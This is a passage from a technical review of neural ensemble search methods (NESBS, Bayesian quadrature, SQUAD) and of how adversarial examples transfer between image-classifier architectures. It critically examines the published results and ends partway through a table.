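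The saving could still be large. For 1,000 candidates and 100 members, at one hour per model, they estimate 1,100 hours of computing instead of 100,000. This estimate assumes one training run per candidate, but their algorithm uses two, which would raise the total to about 2,100 hours. The evidence is thin so far. They report only pilot tests, on advertising data with 50 members, and list full experiments as planned work. In early trials the rule accepted about 85% of the candidates that improved the ensemble and rejected about 70% of those that made it worse, so it does not guarantee that an accepted candidate will improve the ensemble.

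EnsNAS searches for a design whose copies differ from one another. Such designs appear to exist, since copies of AmoebaNet disagreed far more on CIFAR-10 than copies of the random-search architecture did. The EnsNAS formula does not cover ensembles that mix architectures, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues leave to future work.

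## Sampling architectures from a Bayesian posterior

The pool methods choose only among the few hundred architectures that they train. Shu and colleagues set out to search the whole space without a pool. Their method, neural ensemble search via Bayesian sampling (NESBS), has four stages:

1. Train a supernet, updating one randomly drawn candidate at each step.
2. Use the supernet's results on validation images to fit a probability distribution that gives better architectures a higher probability.
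3. Draw several candidate ensembles of $M$ architectures each from that distribution.
4. Estimate each ensemble's validation loss with the shared weights and keep the one with the lowest.

They then train the members of the chosen ensemble from scratch, as most supernet searches do.

### Training the supernet evenly

Shu and colleagues draw candidates uniformly at random so that the supernet can compare them fairly. They prove that every candidate receives the same share of training steps as the number of steps grows without limit. The guarantee is weaker in practice. They trained for 50 passes through 35,000 images in batches of 128, or about 13,700 steps, while DARTS contains about $10^{18}$ finished architectures. Almost none of these were ever sampled, although each operation on a given edge received roughly the same number of updates.

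Giving every network the same number of updates doesn't train them equally either. In *Subnet-Aware Dynamic Supernet Training for Neural Architecture Search*, Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out that networks with more weights need more steps to reach their potential. Among the best 30% of NAS-Bench-201 architectures, they examined the pairs that a uniformly trained supernet ranked in the wrong order on CIFAR-10. The larger network was ranked too low in 76% of those pairs, compared with the roughly 50% expected from an unbiased supernet. Lowering the learning rate more slowly for larger networks reduced this to 63%.

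### A distribution over architectures

Let $D$ be the validation data and $p(D \mid \alpha)$ the probability that a trained network with architecture $\alpha$ gives to all the correct labels. If every architecture is equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(\alpha \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \alpha)\,p(\alpha)}{p(D)} \;\propto\; p(D \mid \alpha).$$

This is the posterior distribution over architectures, and it ranks them exactly as their validation losses do. Nobody can compute it for $10^{18}$ candidates, so Shu and colleagues fit a simpler distribution $q_\phi(\alpha)$ with adjustable parameters $\phi$. They choose $\phi$ to maximise a quantity called the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

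$$\max_\phi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{\alpha \sim q_\phi}\big[\log p(D \mid \alpha)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big[\,q_\phi(\alpha)\,\|\,p(\alpha)\,\big].$$

The first term is high when $q_\phi$ puts its probability on architectures with a low validation loss. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far $q_\phi$ has moved from the uniform starting distribution and penalises concentrating on a few architectures. Maximising the difference brings $q_\phi$ as close to the true posterior as its form allows. Each step of the fit draws one architecture, runs it with the shared weights on a batch of validation images, and adjusts $\phi$ by gradient descent.

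$q_\phi$ has a restrictive form because it samples the operation on each edge independently. Suppose two cells work well, one with convolutions on two edges and the other with pooling on the same two edges. If $q_\phi$ gives each operation a probability of one half on each edge, half of the sampled cells will mix the two operations, regardless of how well such cells perform.

Sampling from the exact posterior would also give an ensemble little variety. The validation set has 15,000 images, so $p(D \mid \alpha) = e^{-15{,}000\,\ell(\alpha)}$, where $\ell(\alpha)$ is the average loss per image. An architecture whose average loss is only 0.001 lower is then $e^{15}$, or about three million, times as probable, and nearly all draws would return the same few designs. In practice, the spread of $q_\phi$ depends on the weight of the loss relative to the divergence term. Shu and colleagues also vary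 the spread directly with a temperature $\tau$, and higher values flatten the distribution. It is therefore safer to treat $q_\phi$ as an adjustable preference for good architectures than as a literal degree of belief in each.

They fit the distribution after training the supernet, whereas some earlier methods learn both together. Learning them together favors operations that look good early, because those operations get more training and then look even better. When they trained each chosen network for 100 epochs, ensembles from the separate fit had a CIFAR-10 error of 4.48% to 4.54%, compared with 4.74% to 4.81% for ensembles from a joint fit.

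### Drawing the members

The simpler way to form an ensemble is Monte Carlo sampling, which draws $M$ architectures independently from $q_\phi$. It draws good architectures more often but leaves their variety to chance, so a sharply peaked distribution may yield near-duplicates and a flat one may yield weak members.

The second way adapts Stein variational gradient descent (SVGD), an existing method that represents a distribution by a set of moving points, or particles. In NESBS there are $M$ particles, and each becomes one member. A kernel $k(x, x')$ measures how close two particles are. Shu and colleagues use the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which can be written

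$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2h^2}\right).$$

It equals 1 when the particles coincide and falls towards 0 as they separate, at a rate set by the width $h$. Their version, SVGD with regularised diversity (SVGD-RD), adds a term with a coefficient $\delta$. With step size $\eta$ and target density $p$, which here is a smoothed form of $q_\phi$, each particle moves as follows:

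$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \frac{\eta}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big[\,k(x_j,x_i)\,\nabla_{x_j}\log p(x_j) \;+\; \nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i) \;-\; \delta\,\nabla_{x_i}k(x_j,x_i)\Big].$$

The first term moves particles towards regions of higher density, which correspond to better architectures. The second pushes them apart and is already present in ordinary SVGD. Shu and colleagues describe the third as a way to control diversity.

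With an RBF kernel the last two terms are really one. The kernel depends only on the difference $x_j - x_i$, so moving one particle has the opposite effect on it to moving the other: $\nabla_{x_i}k = -\nabla_{x_j}k$. Therefore

$$\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i) - \delta\,\nabla_{x_i}k(x_j,x_i) = (1+\delta)\,\nabla_{x_j}k(x_j,x_i) = (1+\delta)\,\frac{x_i-x_j}{h^2}\,k(x_j,x_i).$$

The vector $x_i - x_j$ points away from particle $j$, so the sign of $1+\delta$ determines whether the particles repel or attract each other. Shu and colleagues tune $\delta$ between −2 and 1, a range that allows both repulsion and attraction.

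| $\delta$ | $1+\delta$ | Effect on the particles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | repel each other twice as strongly as in ordinary SVGD |
| 0 | 1 | ordinary SVGD |
| −1 | 0 | no repulsion |
| −2 | −1 | attract each other as strongly as ordinary SVGD repels them |

Their experiments suggest why weaker repulsion can help. The best ensembles came from a smaller $\delta$ when the distribution was flat ($\tau = 10$) and from a larger $\delta$ when it was sharp ($\tau = 0.1$). A flat distribution hardly distinguishes good architectures from bad, so strong repulsion drives members into poor regions. The name "regularised diversity" is still misleading, because the setting may pull the members together.

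SVGD needs a smooth space, but architectures are discrete. Shu and colleagues therefore represent each choice of operation as a one-hot vector, place a Gaussian on each vector, and convert every particle at the end to the nearest valid operations. They set each Gaussian's variance to the number of operations, so with the eight operations of DARTS the standard deviation is about 2.8, while the centres are only 1.4 apart. The Gaussians overlap so much that the smoothed distribution has a single peak. Every particle moves toward that peak, and only repulsion, the random starting positions and early stopping keep them apart. With $\delta$ below −1, they could all end at the same architecture, which would make the result a deep ensemble.

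In the DARTS experiments, stages 3 and 4 sampled only five ensembles and kept the best, although the space allows about $10^{54}$ ordered choices of three architectures. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the distribution the ensembles were sampled from, and comparing the five can only correct for an unlucky draw.

### Different losses and different predictions

Shu and colleagues argue that the posterior captures variety as well as quality. If the loss $L$ can change by at most $\gamma$ times the change in a network's output (a Lipschitz condition), then for two networks $f_1$ and $f_2$

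$$\lVert f_1 - f_2 \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\big|L(f_1) - L(f_2)\big|.$$

Networks with different losses must therefore make different predictions. The inequality is correct, but it is uninformative when two networks have equal losses, which is the case that matters most for an ensemble. Suppose one network gives the correct labels of two images probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and 0.9. Each has an average loss of 0.40, so the bound guarantees only that their predictions differ by at least zero. Yet averaging their predictions lowers the loss to 0.36. The bound is largest when one network is much worse than the other, which is a poor reason to combine them.

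SVGD-RD's particles repel each other according to how many operations they differ in, regardless of their losses, so the method does not rely directly on this bound. The number of differing operations is a more sensible proxy, and it gets some support from Zaidi and colleagues' finding that slightly mutated architectures predict much as their parents do. Neither quantity measures what the networks predict. Only the last stage takes predictions into account, by averaging those the candidates make with shared weights.

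### How well a supernet ranks ensembles

Stages 2 and 4 assume that an architecture's performance with shared weights indicates its performance after separate training. Shu and colleagues tested this by training ten DARTS architectures separately and comparing estimated with true performance, both for the individual networks and for the ensembles formed from them. The first row of the table gives Spearman's rank correlation between estimated and true performance, where 0 means no relation. The second gives the share of the estimated top 30% that was also in the true top 30%.

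| Networks per ensemble | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.12 |
| Agreement on the top 30% | 33% | 20% | 31% | 25% |

They call the estimates "informative and effective", which is generous. Picking at random would put 30% of the choices in the true top 30%, so the agreement is no better than chance at any ensemble size. The correlation of 0.65 for single networks is respectable, but with ten architectures it is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.03 to 0.9. The larger ensembles add less evidence than their number suggests, because all 120 sets of three recombine the same ten networks. Sets of seven are especially hard to rank because any two of them share at least four members, so their true losses lie close together.

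In *How Does Weight Sharing Help in Neural Architecture Search?*, Zhang, Zhang and Yang (2020) ran a broader test on single networks, also with uniformly trained supernets. On DARTS, the rank correlation reached 0.54 after 64 passes through the data, then fell to about 0.2 with longer training. On NAS-Bench-201, it reached 0.7. They conclude that a supernet can identify the top 10% of architectures but does not reliably identify the best one. That may be enough for an ensemble, which needs several good members rather than the single best architecture.

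They also found, more worryingly for ensembles, that supernets trained for different lengths of time produced similar rankings even where those rankings were wrong, so the errors come from weight sharing itself and not from chance in one run. On NAS-Bench-201, for example, the shared weights made a 3×3 convolution look like the best operation between a cell's input and output, while almost all of the top architectures have a skip connection there. Such a bias affects every draw from $q_\phi$, so the ensemble members will tend to share the same overrated operation, and running the search again with a new supernet will not remove the bias.

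Better supernet training improves the ranking of architectures. *FairNAS* (2019) introduced the idea of training fairness that Shu and colleagues follow, and it evaluates supernets by Kendall's tau, the share of architecture pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. Jeon and colleagues measured a tau of 0.751 for uniform sampling on CIFAR-10, using 400 NAS-Bench-201 architectures spread across the range of accuracy, which means about 88% of pairs were in the right order. Their changes to the training raised tau to 0.814, or about 91% of pairs.

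Those results come from the smaller space, and on DARTS a better ranking may not matter much. *An Analysis of Super-Net Heuristics in Weight-Sharing NAS* (2021) correlated how well supernets ranked architectures with the quality of the architectures that searches using them found. Depending on the measure, the correlation was 0.38 to 0.57 on NAS-Bench-201 but only 0.08 to 0.20 on DARTS. A likely reason is that good designs are common in DARTS, so a search with a mediocre ranking still finds one.

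An architecture search can come across a good candidate but fail to select it. In *LESS*, Gandhi, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 24 pairs of searches for a single architecture on NAS-Bench-201. In one search of each pair, the supernet received six short training updates before scoring each candidate, balanced so that every operation on every edge ran once per update. The validation accuracy of the best architecture encountered hardly changed, from 90.68% without the updates to 90.73% with them, but the gap between that architecture and the one the search returned shrank from 1.28 percentage points to 0.75. NESBS could have the same problem in its last stage, where it compares whole ensembles and its estimates are weakest.

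### Results of NESBS on ordinary images

For the main test, Shu and colleagues trained three-member ensembles of full-sized DARTS networks for 600 epochs. The table gives percentages, and the disagreement column is not normalised.

| Ensemble | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error | Average member error, CIFAR-10 | Disagreement, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble, DARTS | 2.42 | 14.56 | 2.69 | 2.08 |
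| NES-RS | 2.50 | 15.24 | 2.87 | 2.29 |
| NESBS, Monte Carlo | 2.41 | 14.70 | 2.80 | 2.57 |
| NESBS, SVGD-RD | 2.36 | 14.55 | 2.78 | 2.27 |

The NESBS search took 0.2 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), compared with 0.7 for NES-RS and 1 for the original DARTS search. These figures exclude the final training of the members. The shorter search time is the method's clearest achievement. NESBS was faster even though NES-RS had a pool of only 50 networks here, compared with the 400 that Zaidi and colleagues used on CIFAR.

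The gain in accuracy is much less certain. Both test sets have 10,000 images, so SVGD-RD made six fewer mistakes than the deep ensemble on CIFAR-10 and one fewer on CIFAR-100. Retraining could easily reverse differences this small, and the comparison doesn't include the variation between runs. The NESBS members also had about 3.7 million weights each on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.3 million for the DARTS cell. SVGD-RD's lead over NES-RS is larger, at 14 images on CIFAR-10 and 69 on CIFAR-100.

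On ImageNet, both versions of NESBS had an error of 22.3%, against 23.4% for NES-RS. Size again complicates the comparison, because the NESBS members performed 522 to 562 million multiplications per image and the NES-RS members 432 million. The comparison did not include a deep ensemble.

The NAS-Bench-201 results do include the variation over three trials. On CIFAR-10, the deep ensemble had an error of 5.75%, slightly lower than Monte Carlo sampling (5.76%) and SVGD-RD (5.92%). On CIFAR-100, the error was 25.0% for SVGD-RD and 25.3% for the deep ensemble. SVGD-RD's only sizeable gain was on the downsampled ImageNet images, where its error was 52.7% (standard error 0.35), compared with 54.7% for the deep ensemble.

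These numbers also bear on the first premise, that different architectures make different mistakes. Dividing disagreement by the average member error, as Zaidi and colleagues do, gives 0.82 for SVGD-RD and 0.77 for copies of DARTS. The calculation used earlier for NES-RS shows that a second member also misclassifies at least 59% of the images that one member gets wrong for SVGD-RD, and at least 61% for the DARTS copies. Monte Carlo sampling gives more diverse members, with a ratio of 0.92 and a minimum overlap of 54%. SVGD-RD therefore produced less diversity than plain random draws, despite controlling for it explicitly, and its slightly lower error came from slightly better members. Tuning $\delta$ for a low validation loss could well have this effect, since that loss rewards accuracy.

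### Ensembling as integration

Hamid, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Quadrature for Neural Ensemble Search*, also start from a posterior over architectures but do without a supernet. They begin with the prediction one would make with unlimited computing, which averages over every architecture in proportion to its posterior probability:

$$\sum_{\alpha} p(\alpha \mid D)\, f_\alpha(x) \;\approx\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, f_{\alpha_m}(x).$$

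Here $f_\alpha(x)$ is the list of class probabilities that a trained network with architecture $\alpha$ assigns to image $x$, and $D$ is the data. This kind of averaging is called marginalisation. The right-hand side is an ensemble that approximates the full sum using $M$ terms with weights $w_m$. Estimating an integral or a large sum from a few well-placed points is called quadrature, so choosing an ensemble means picking the points and their weights.

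Bayesian quadrature picks the points using a statistical model of the function to be summed. The model is a Gaussian process, which predicts the function's value at unmeasured points and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. Hamid and colleagues use one to predict the likelihood $p(D \mid \alpha)$ of architectures they have not trained. It treats two cells as similar if they share many small patterns of connected operations. They model the square root of the likelihood, because an ordinary Gaussian process could predict a negative likelihood, which is impossible. On held-out architectures, this reduced the prediction error from 9.6 to 4.1 on ImageNet-16-120 and from 6.2 to 5.8 on CIFAR-100.

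The search on the NAS-Bench-201 space runs as follows:

1. Train ten random architectures and record their likelihoods.
2. Fit the Gaussian process, which gives every other architecture a predicted value $\mu(\alpha)$ and an uncertainty $\Sigma(\alpha,\alpha)$.
3. Train the architecture with the highest score $\Sigma(\alpha,\alpha)\,\mu(\alpha)^2\,\pi(\alpha)^2$, where $\pi$ is the prior.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until 150 architectures have been through training.

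The score is high where the likelihood is probably large but still uncertain. A search for a single best architecture would look for improvements on the best one found so far, whereas averaging over the posterior requires covering every region with substantial probability.

Hamid and colleagues expect their method to do best when the likelihood has narrow peaks scattered across the search space. The peaks are narrow because the likelihood is exponential in the number of images, so a small rise in the average loss lowers it sharply. An evolutionary search makes small mutations to good architectures and can remain near the first peak it finds. NESBS has trouble because its distribution picks each operation independently, so it cannot describe several separate peaks without also covering the architectures between them. Equal weights add to the difficulty, because an ensemble member that just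 misses a peak counts as much as one at the top.

### Choosing members and weights

Hamid and colleagues choose the ensemble from the 150 trained networks in two ways. BQ-R, which stays close to the Bayesian theory, selects $M$ networks and gives each a nonnegative weight, aiming for their weighted averages to reproduce certain averages over the estimated posterior of all 150.

BQ-S is a heuristic based on stacking, which learns the ensemble weights that give the lowest loss on validation images. It first learns weights for all 150 networks and keeps the $M$ networks with the largest. It then divides each excluded network's weight among the kept networks in proportion to their similarity to it. Suppose two kept networks have weights of 0.5 and 0.3, and an excluded network has a weight of 0.2. If the excluded network's similarity is 0.6 to the first and 0.2 to the second, three quarters of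 its weight goes to the first, and the final weights are 0.65 and 0.35.

The table shows test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten repeats. NES-RE is the evolutionary method of Zaidi and colleagues, and the random ensembles have unselected members.

| Method | CIFAR-100, 3 members | CIFAR-100, 10 members | ImageNet-16-120, 3 members | ImageNet-16-120, 10 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ensemble | 69.2 | 74.7 | 39.7 | 45.1 |
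| NES-RE | 76.6 | 79.4 | 52.0 | 54.5 |
| NESBS, reimplemented | 66.2 | 69.1 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
| BQ-R | 71.9 | 75.5 | 46.7 | 52.3 |
| BQ-S | 76.6 | 78.6 | 52.2 | 54.7 |

BQ-S and NES-RE perform about equally well, though NES-RE is slightly better on CIFAR-100 when the ensembles are large. The case for scattered peaks is therefore unproven in this search space. Hamid and colleagues also applied the same stacking procedure to pools built in different ways. The evolutionary pool gave the best three-member ensemble on CIFAR-100 (77.1%, against 76.6% for quadrature), and the quadrature pool gave the best one on ImageNet-16-120 (52.2%, against 51.9%). A pool built by searching for the single best architecture came last on both, at 76.1% and 51.4%. This supports their more basic point that finding a good set of networks is a different task from finding a single good network.

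BQ-S is clearly more accurate than BQ-R, although BQ-R follows the theory more closely. Hamid and colleagues attribute this to BQ-R not using the validation images. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) give a more general reason. They argue that Bayesian averaging is flawed when none of the candidate models is the true source of the data, and they recommend stacking instead. Their criticism applies here because no cell in NAS-Bench-201 generated the CIFAR-100 images. Stacking also suits an ensemble better because it measures which combination of architectures predicts best, whereas a posterior measures which single architecture best explains the data. BQ-R is better calibrated, meaning that its confidence more closely matches how often it is right. With ten members on ImageNet-16-120, the average gap between confidence and accuracy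 was 0.018 for BQ-R and 0.072 for BQ-S.

The low scores for NESBS need care because Hamid and colleagues found no public code and wrote their own version. It had no supernet, and they fitted the distribution to the 150 architectures with the highest validation likelihoods. On CIFAR-100 it was less accurate than a random ensemble, with an error of 33.8% for three members, while Shu and colleagues reported 25.0% in the same search space. On ImageNet-16-120, accuracy stayed between 45.6% and 45.7% with three, five or ten members, and the best single architecture scored 45.9%. Adding members has no effect if they are all the same network, so the sampler had probably collapsed onto one architecture. This is weak evidence about NESBS with a supernet, but it fits the danger noted above, that the particles have only one peak to move towards.

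### A larger space, and corrupted images

Hamid and colleagues also compared BQ-S with NES-RE on 614,625 architectures that are all subnetworks of one large trained network. On CIFAR-100, ten-member ensembles reached 74.7% accuracy with BQ-S and 74.3% with NES-RE. BQ-S was also better calibrated, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 0.045, against 0.069 for NES-RE. Increasing the ensemble from three members to ten raised accuracy by only 0.3 points for BQ-S and 0.1 for NES-RE. The same increase brought two to three points in NAS-Bench-201, where each architecture has its own weights, so extra members seem to add little when the networks share weights.

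Hamid and colleagues then tested these ensembles on corrupted images. They chose the members using only clean validation images. Zaidi and colleagues had used corrupted validation images, which Hamid and colleagues consider unrealistic because users seldom have examples of the shift in advance. At the highest severity on CIFAR-100, ten-member ensembles reached 34.4% accuracy with BQ-S and 34.1% with NES-RE, so the search method hardly affected accuracy. It affected calibration more, with a calibration gap of 0.257 for BQ-S and 0.331 for NES-RE. The experiment had no deep ensemble for comparison, so it cannot show whether using different architectures helps under shift when the validation images are clean.

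In the first search space, Bayesian quadrature loses the main computational advantage of NESBS because it needs 150 separately trained networks, which brings its compute closer to that of building a pool. In the second space, a single training run supplies all the candidates, but the ensemble members share weights and combining them helps little.

### Reusing the sampler for early exits

*SQUAD* uses the NESBS procedure in an ensemble designed to reduce the computation needed to run several networks on every image. Its members are early-exit networks, which have extra classifiers partway through and can stop at one of them if the image is easy. These networks usually stop when they are confident enough, but a single network is often confidently wrong. In *SQUAD*, three members vote at each exit, starting with the one that needs the least computation, and the vote ends when two agree.

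Agreement alone is not enough to stop. The method also computes a lower bound on the voters' average confidence from a t-test, and the bound must exceed a threshold, which is 0.95 on CIFAR-10. For two voters with confidences $a$ and $b$, the bound is

$$\frac{a+b}{2} - 6.31\,\frac{|a-b|}{2}.$$

Confidences of 0.99 and 0.985 give 0.972, so the ensemble stops, while 0.99 and 0.97 give 0.917, so it goes on to the next exit. With only two voters, the test mostly checks whether their confidences are nearly equal. A plain average of the confidences was slightly more accurate on CIFAR-10 (97.03% against 96.97%) and used slightly less computation.

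*SQUAD* searches for ensemble members in the same stages as NESBS, with three changes. The posterior is based on the loss summed over all exits, so architectures must do well at every depth. The supernet learns which operations to prefer while it trains, with a penalty on computation, instead of sampling candidates uniformly. This brings back the uneven training that Shu and colleagues tried to avoid. Finally, *SQUAD* sets $\delta$ to −1.3. Its formula multiplies the repulsion between particles by $1+\delta$, which is −0.3 here, so the particles weakly attract each other, although the paper describes $\delta$ as strengthening the repulsion.

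The members of the *SQUAD* ensemble still disagree more than those of NESBS, on 3.15% of CIFAR-10 images at the last exit compared with 2.27%. This is weak evidence that the designs are complementary, because the figures are not normalised and the *SQUAD* ensemble is less accurate on CIFAR-10. The NESBS figures are also identical to those Shu and colleagues published, so they are not an independent replication.

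*SQUAD* counts multiply-accumulate operations in two ways. The first counts only those of the slowest member whose vote was needed at each exit, which approximates the waiting time when the members run in parallel. The second adds up the operations of all three members. By the first measure, *SQUAD* needed 206 million operations per CIFAR-10 image, 70% fewer than the NESBS ensemble's 694 million. *SQUAD* was less accurate than the NESBS ensemble on CIFAR-10 (96.97% against 97.64%) and CIFAR-100 (82.20% against 85.45%), but more accurate on ImageNet-16-120 (57.05% against 56.15%).

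When total computation is the limit, one ordinary member of the NESBS ensemble is more accurate on CIFAR-100 than the whole *SQUAD* ensemble and needs less computation. A single member averages 83.5% accuracy with about 671 million operations per image, a third of the 2,014 million that the three members use together. The *SQUAD* ensemble reaches 82.2% with 879 million in total. If the hardware can run three networks in parallel, though, *SQUAD*'s early exits shorten the wait considerably.

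## Does an attack on one architecture fool another?

The second premise is that a perturbation made to fool one architecture tends not to fool others. This can be tested with the transfer rate, the share of adversarial examples made on one network (the source) that also fool another (the target). Predictive disagreement is not enough, because it is measured on unaltered images.

### Measuring transfer

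Mahmood and colleagues collect $m$ images that the source $i$ and the target $j$ both label correctly, attack each image on the source, and count how many of the results the target mislabels. If $A_i(x_k)$ is the altered version of image $x_k$, $y_k$ its true label and $C_j$ the label that the target gives, the transfer rate is

$$t_{i \to j} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,C_j(A_i(x_k)) \neq y_k\,\big],$$

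where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Leaving out images that either network already gets wrong keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count. *TRS* (2021), a paper on training ensembles whose members share fewer weaknesses, also requires the altered image to fool the source. The two definitions nearly coincide when the attack almost always succeeds on the source, as strong attacks do on ordinarily trained networks.

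A transfer rate depends on the attack and the perturbation budget. It also depends on the direction of transfer, so $t_{i \to j}$ and $t_{j \to i}$ can differ widely.

### Why disagreement is a poor substitute

Two toy classifiers show how far disagreement and transfer can diverge. Each takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and outputs yes or no. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.3.

Suppose classifier A outputs yes when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, and B outputs yes when $x_1 + x_2 > 0.2$. Five ordinary inputs have sums of 0.4, 0.4, −0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Both classifiers are correct on the first three inputs, and they disagree on the other two. An attack on A moves the sum by 0.6 towards the wrong answer, which changes the first three sums to −0.2, −0.2 and 0.3. Both classifiers misclassify all three. The same shift also works as an attack on B, so the transfer rate is 100% in both directions,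 even though A and B disagree on 40% of the ordinary inputs.

Now suppose A answers yes when $x_1 > 0$ and B answers yes when $x_2 > 0$. In ordinary inputs the two numbers are always equal, as in (0.2, 0.2), so A and B never disagree. An attack on A changes only $x_1$, giving (−0.1, 0.2), which fools A but not B, so the transfer rate is 0%. An attacker who knows both classifiers can still fool both with (−0.1, −0.1) within the same budget, because the $\ell_\infty$ measure limits each value separately. Low transfer therefore protects the ensemble only if the attacker has to work from one member.

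Real networks lie between these extremes. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, measured transfer in both directions for all 2,346 pairs of 69 ImageNet networks, and also how much averaging each pair's predictions reduced errors on ordinary images. The correlation between transfer and error reduction was −0.32, so pairs that shared fewer adversarial weaknesses made somewhat better ensembles. This accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, although they call the relationship strong. Choosing networks for their combined accuracy, as ensemble search does, therefore gives little control over transfer.

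### Aligned gradients and smooth losses

Transfer depends first on whether the same direction of change hurts both networks. Suppose an attacker moves an image a distance $\epsilon$, in ordinary Euclidean length, in the direction that raises the source's loss fastest. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss $\ell$, and let $\theta$ be the angle between the two networks' gradients. The target's loss then changes by

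$$\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) = \epsilon\,\lVert g \rVert \cos\theta + r, \qquad |r| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\epsilon^2.$$

If the gradients point the same way, $\cos\theta = 1$ and the step raises the target's loss as much as a step computed on the target itself. If they are perpendicular, the first term vanishes. The remainder $r$ depends on $\beta$, which limits how fast the loss gradient can change between nearby images and is smaller for a smoother loss.

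For example, if a target gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, its loss is 0.11. The label is safe as long as its probability stays above 0.5, so the loss must rise by at least 0.59 for the attack to work. With perpendicular gradients, $\epsilon = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4$, the loss can rise by at most 0.5, and the attack fails. With $\beta = 40$, it could rise by as much as 5, so perpendicular gradients no longer guarantee that the attack fails.

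Goodfellow and colleagues' linear classifiers are the case $\beta = 0$, in which gradient alignment alone determines whether an attack transfers. At the other extreme, *TRS* points out that two models can have jagged decision boundaries that are arbitrarily close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. Its CIFAR-10 experiments support this, since an ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients had zero accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.01.

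*TRS* also proves an upper limit on transfer for attacks that aim at a particular wrong label:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\le\; \frac{\xi_F + \xi_G}{\ell_{\min} - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the two networks' average losses on ordinary data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the lowest loss either network assigns to the attacker's chosen label before the attack, $B$ is the largest gradient length, and $S$ is the largest cosine between the gradients at any input. The formula applies only when the denominator is positive.

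A numerical example suggests that alignment has a modest effect on this limit. Let both average losses be 0.1, $\ell_{\min} = 5$, $\epsilon B = 1$ and $\beta\epsilon^2 = 0.5$. The limit is 8.0% with identical gradients ($S = 1$) and 7.2% with perpendicular ones ($S = 0$). Making the losses rougher, so that $\beta\epsilon^2 = 2.5$, raises the limit for perpendicular gradients to 25%. The example also assumes networks that are already robust. The 8.0% limit applies to two identical networks, for which transfer is the same as a successful attack, so each network must resist at least 92% of these attacks on its own. Ordinarily trained networks resist almost none. The theorem therefore identifies the right factors but does not guarantee low transfer between networks like those that ensemble search returns.

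Chen, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, compared the gradients of convolutional networks and vision transformers and found that models with more similar architectures had more similar gradients. If that holds generally, premise 2 is most plausible for very different architectures.

### Transfer between and within families

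Mahmood and colleagues tested every pair among eight CIFAR-10 networks, using a budget of 0.031 and 1,000 images per pair. They ran three attacks on each source (FGSM, PGD and iterated FGSM with momentum) and kept the highest transfer rate. The table gives the rates, in percent, for six of the networks. Where source and target have the same name, the source is an independently trained copy.

| Source ↓ / Target → | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-M-R50 | BiT-M-R101x3 | ResNet-56 | ResNet-164 |
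|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 99.6 | 88.9 | 43.4 | 45.0 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| ViT-L-16 | 78.4 | 89.6 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 13.0 | 14.8 |
| BiT-M-R50 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 100.0 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 20.3 | 13.7 | 75.9 | 100.0 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| ResNet-56 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 22.5 | 11.8 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| ResNet-164 | 8.1 | 5.0 | 22.3 | 11.2 | 83.6 | 85.7 |

Copies of one design transfer to each other 86% to 100% of the time, so a new random start gives a deep ensemble very little protection. Changing the family helps a lot. Examples made on BiT-M-R50 fooled ViT-L-16 only 5.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, 15.5% on CIFAR-100 and 11.8% on ImageNet. In the other direction, though, the rates were 42.5%, 47.6% and 34.3%. An ensemble of these two networks would be in much more danger from an attacker who held the transformer than from one who held the convolutional network. (The ImageNet tests used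 twice the budget and a version of ViT-L-16 that takes larger images, so the three collections are not directly comparable.)

Adversarial examples mostly transfer well between networks in the same family. ResNet-164 has nearly three times as many layers as ResNet-56, yet examples made on ResNet-56 fooled it slightly more often than they fooled another ResNet-56. On ImageNet, however, examples transferred between two BiT networks of very different sizes only 25% of the time in one direction and 28% in the other.

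The model families in this experiment differ in more than architecture. BiT networks and ResNets are both convolutional, but on CIFAR-10 transfer between them was only 7% to 23%. The BiT networks had first trained on a much larger image collection, which may explain part of the difference. That early training cannot explain the low transfer from BiT networks to transformers, because the transformers had the same kind. Image size also affects transfer. On ImageNet, the ordinary ViT-L-16 and its larger-image version share a basic design, but examples from the ordinary version fooled the larger-image one 64.5% of the time, and the reverse rate was 43.4%.

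Hwang and colleagues tried to separate the effects of architecture from those of training. They chose 69 networks with 79% to 83% accuracy, and also trained many versions of two fixed designs, ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-S. They attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255, on 5,000 ImageNet images, and averaged the transfer rates in the two directions for each pair. They report the results on a logarithmic scale, and the table converts their averages back to transfer rates.

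| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random start only | 69% | 67% |
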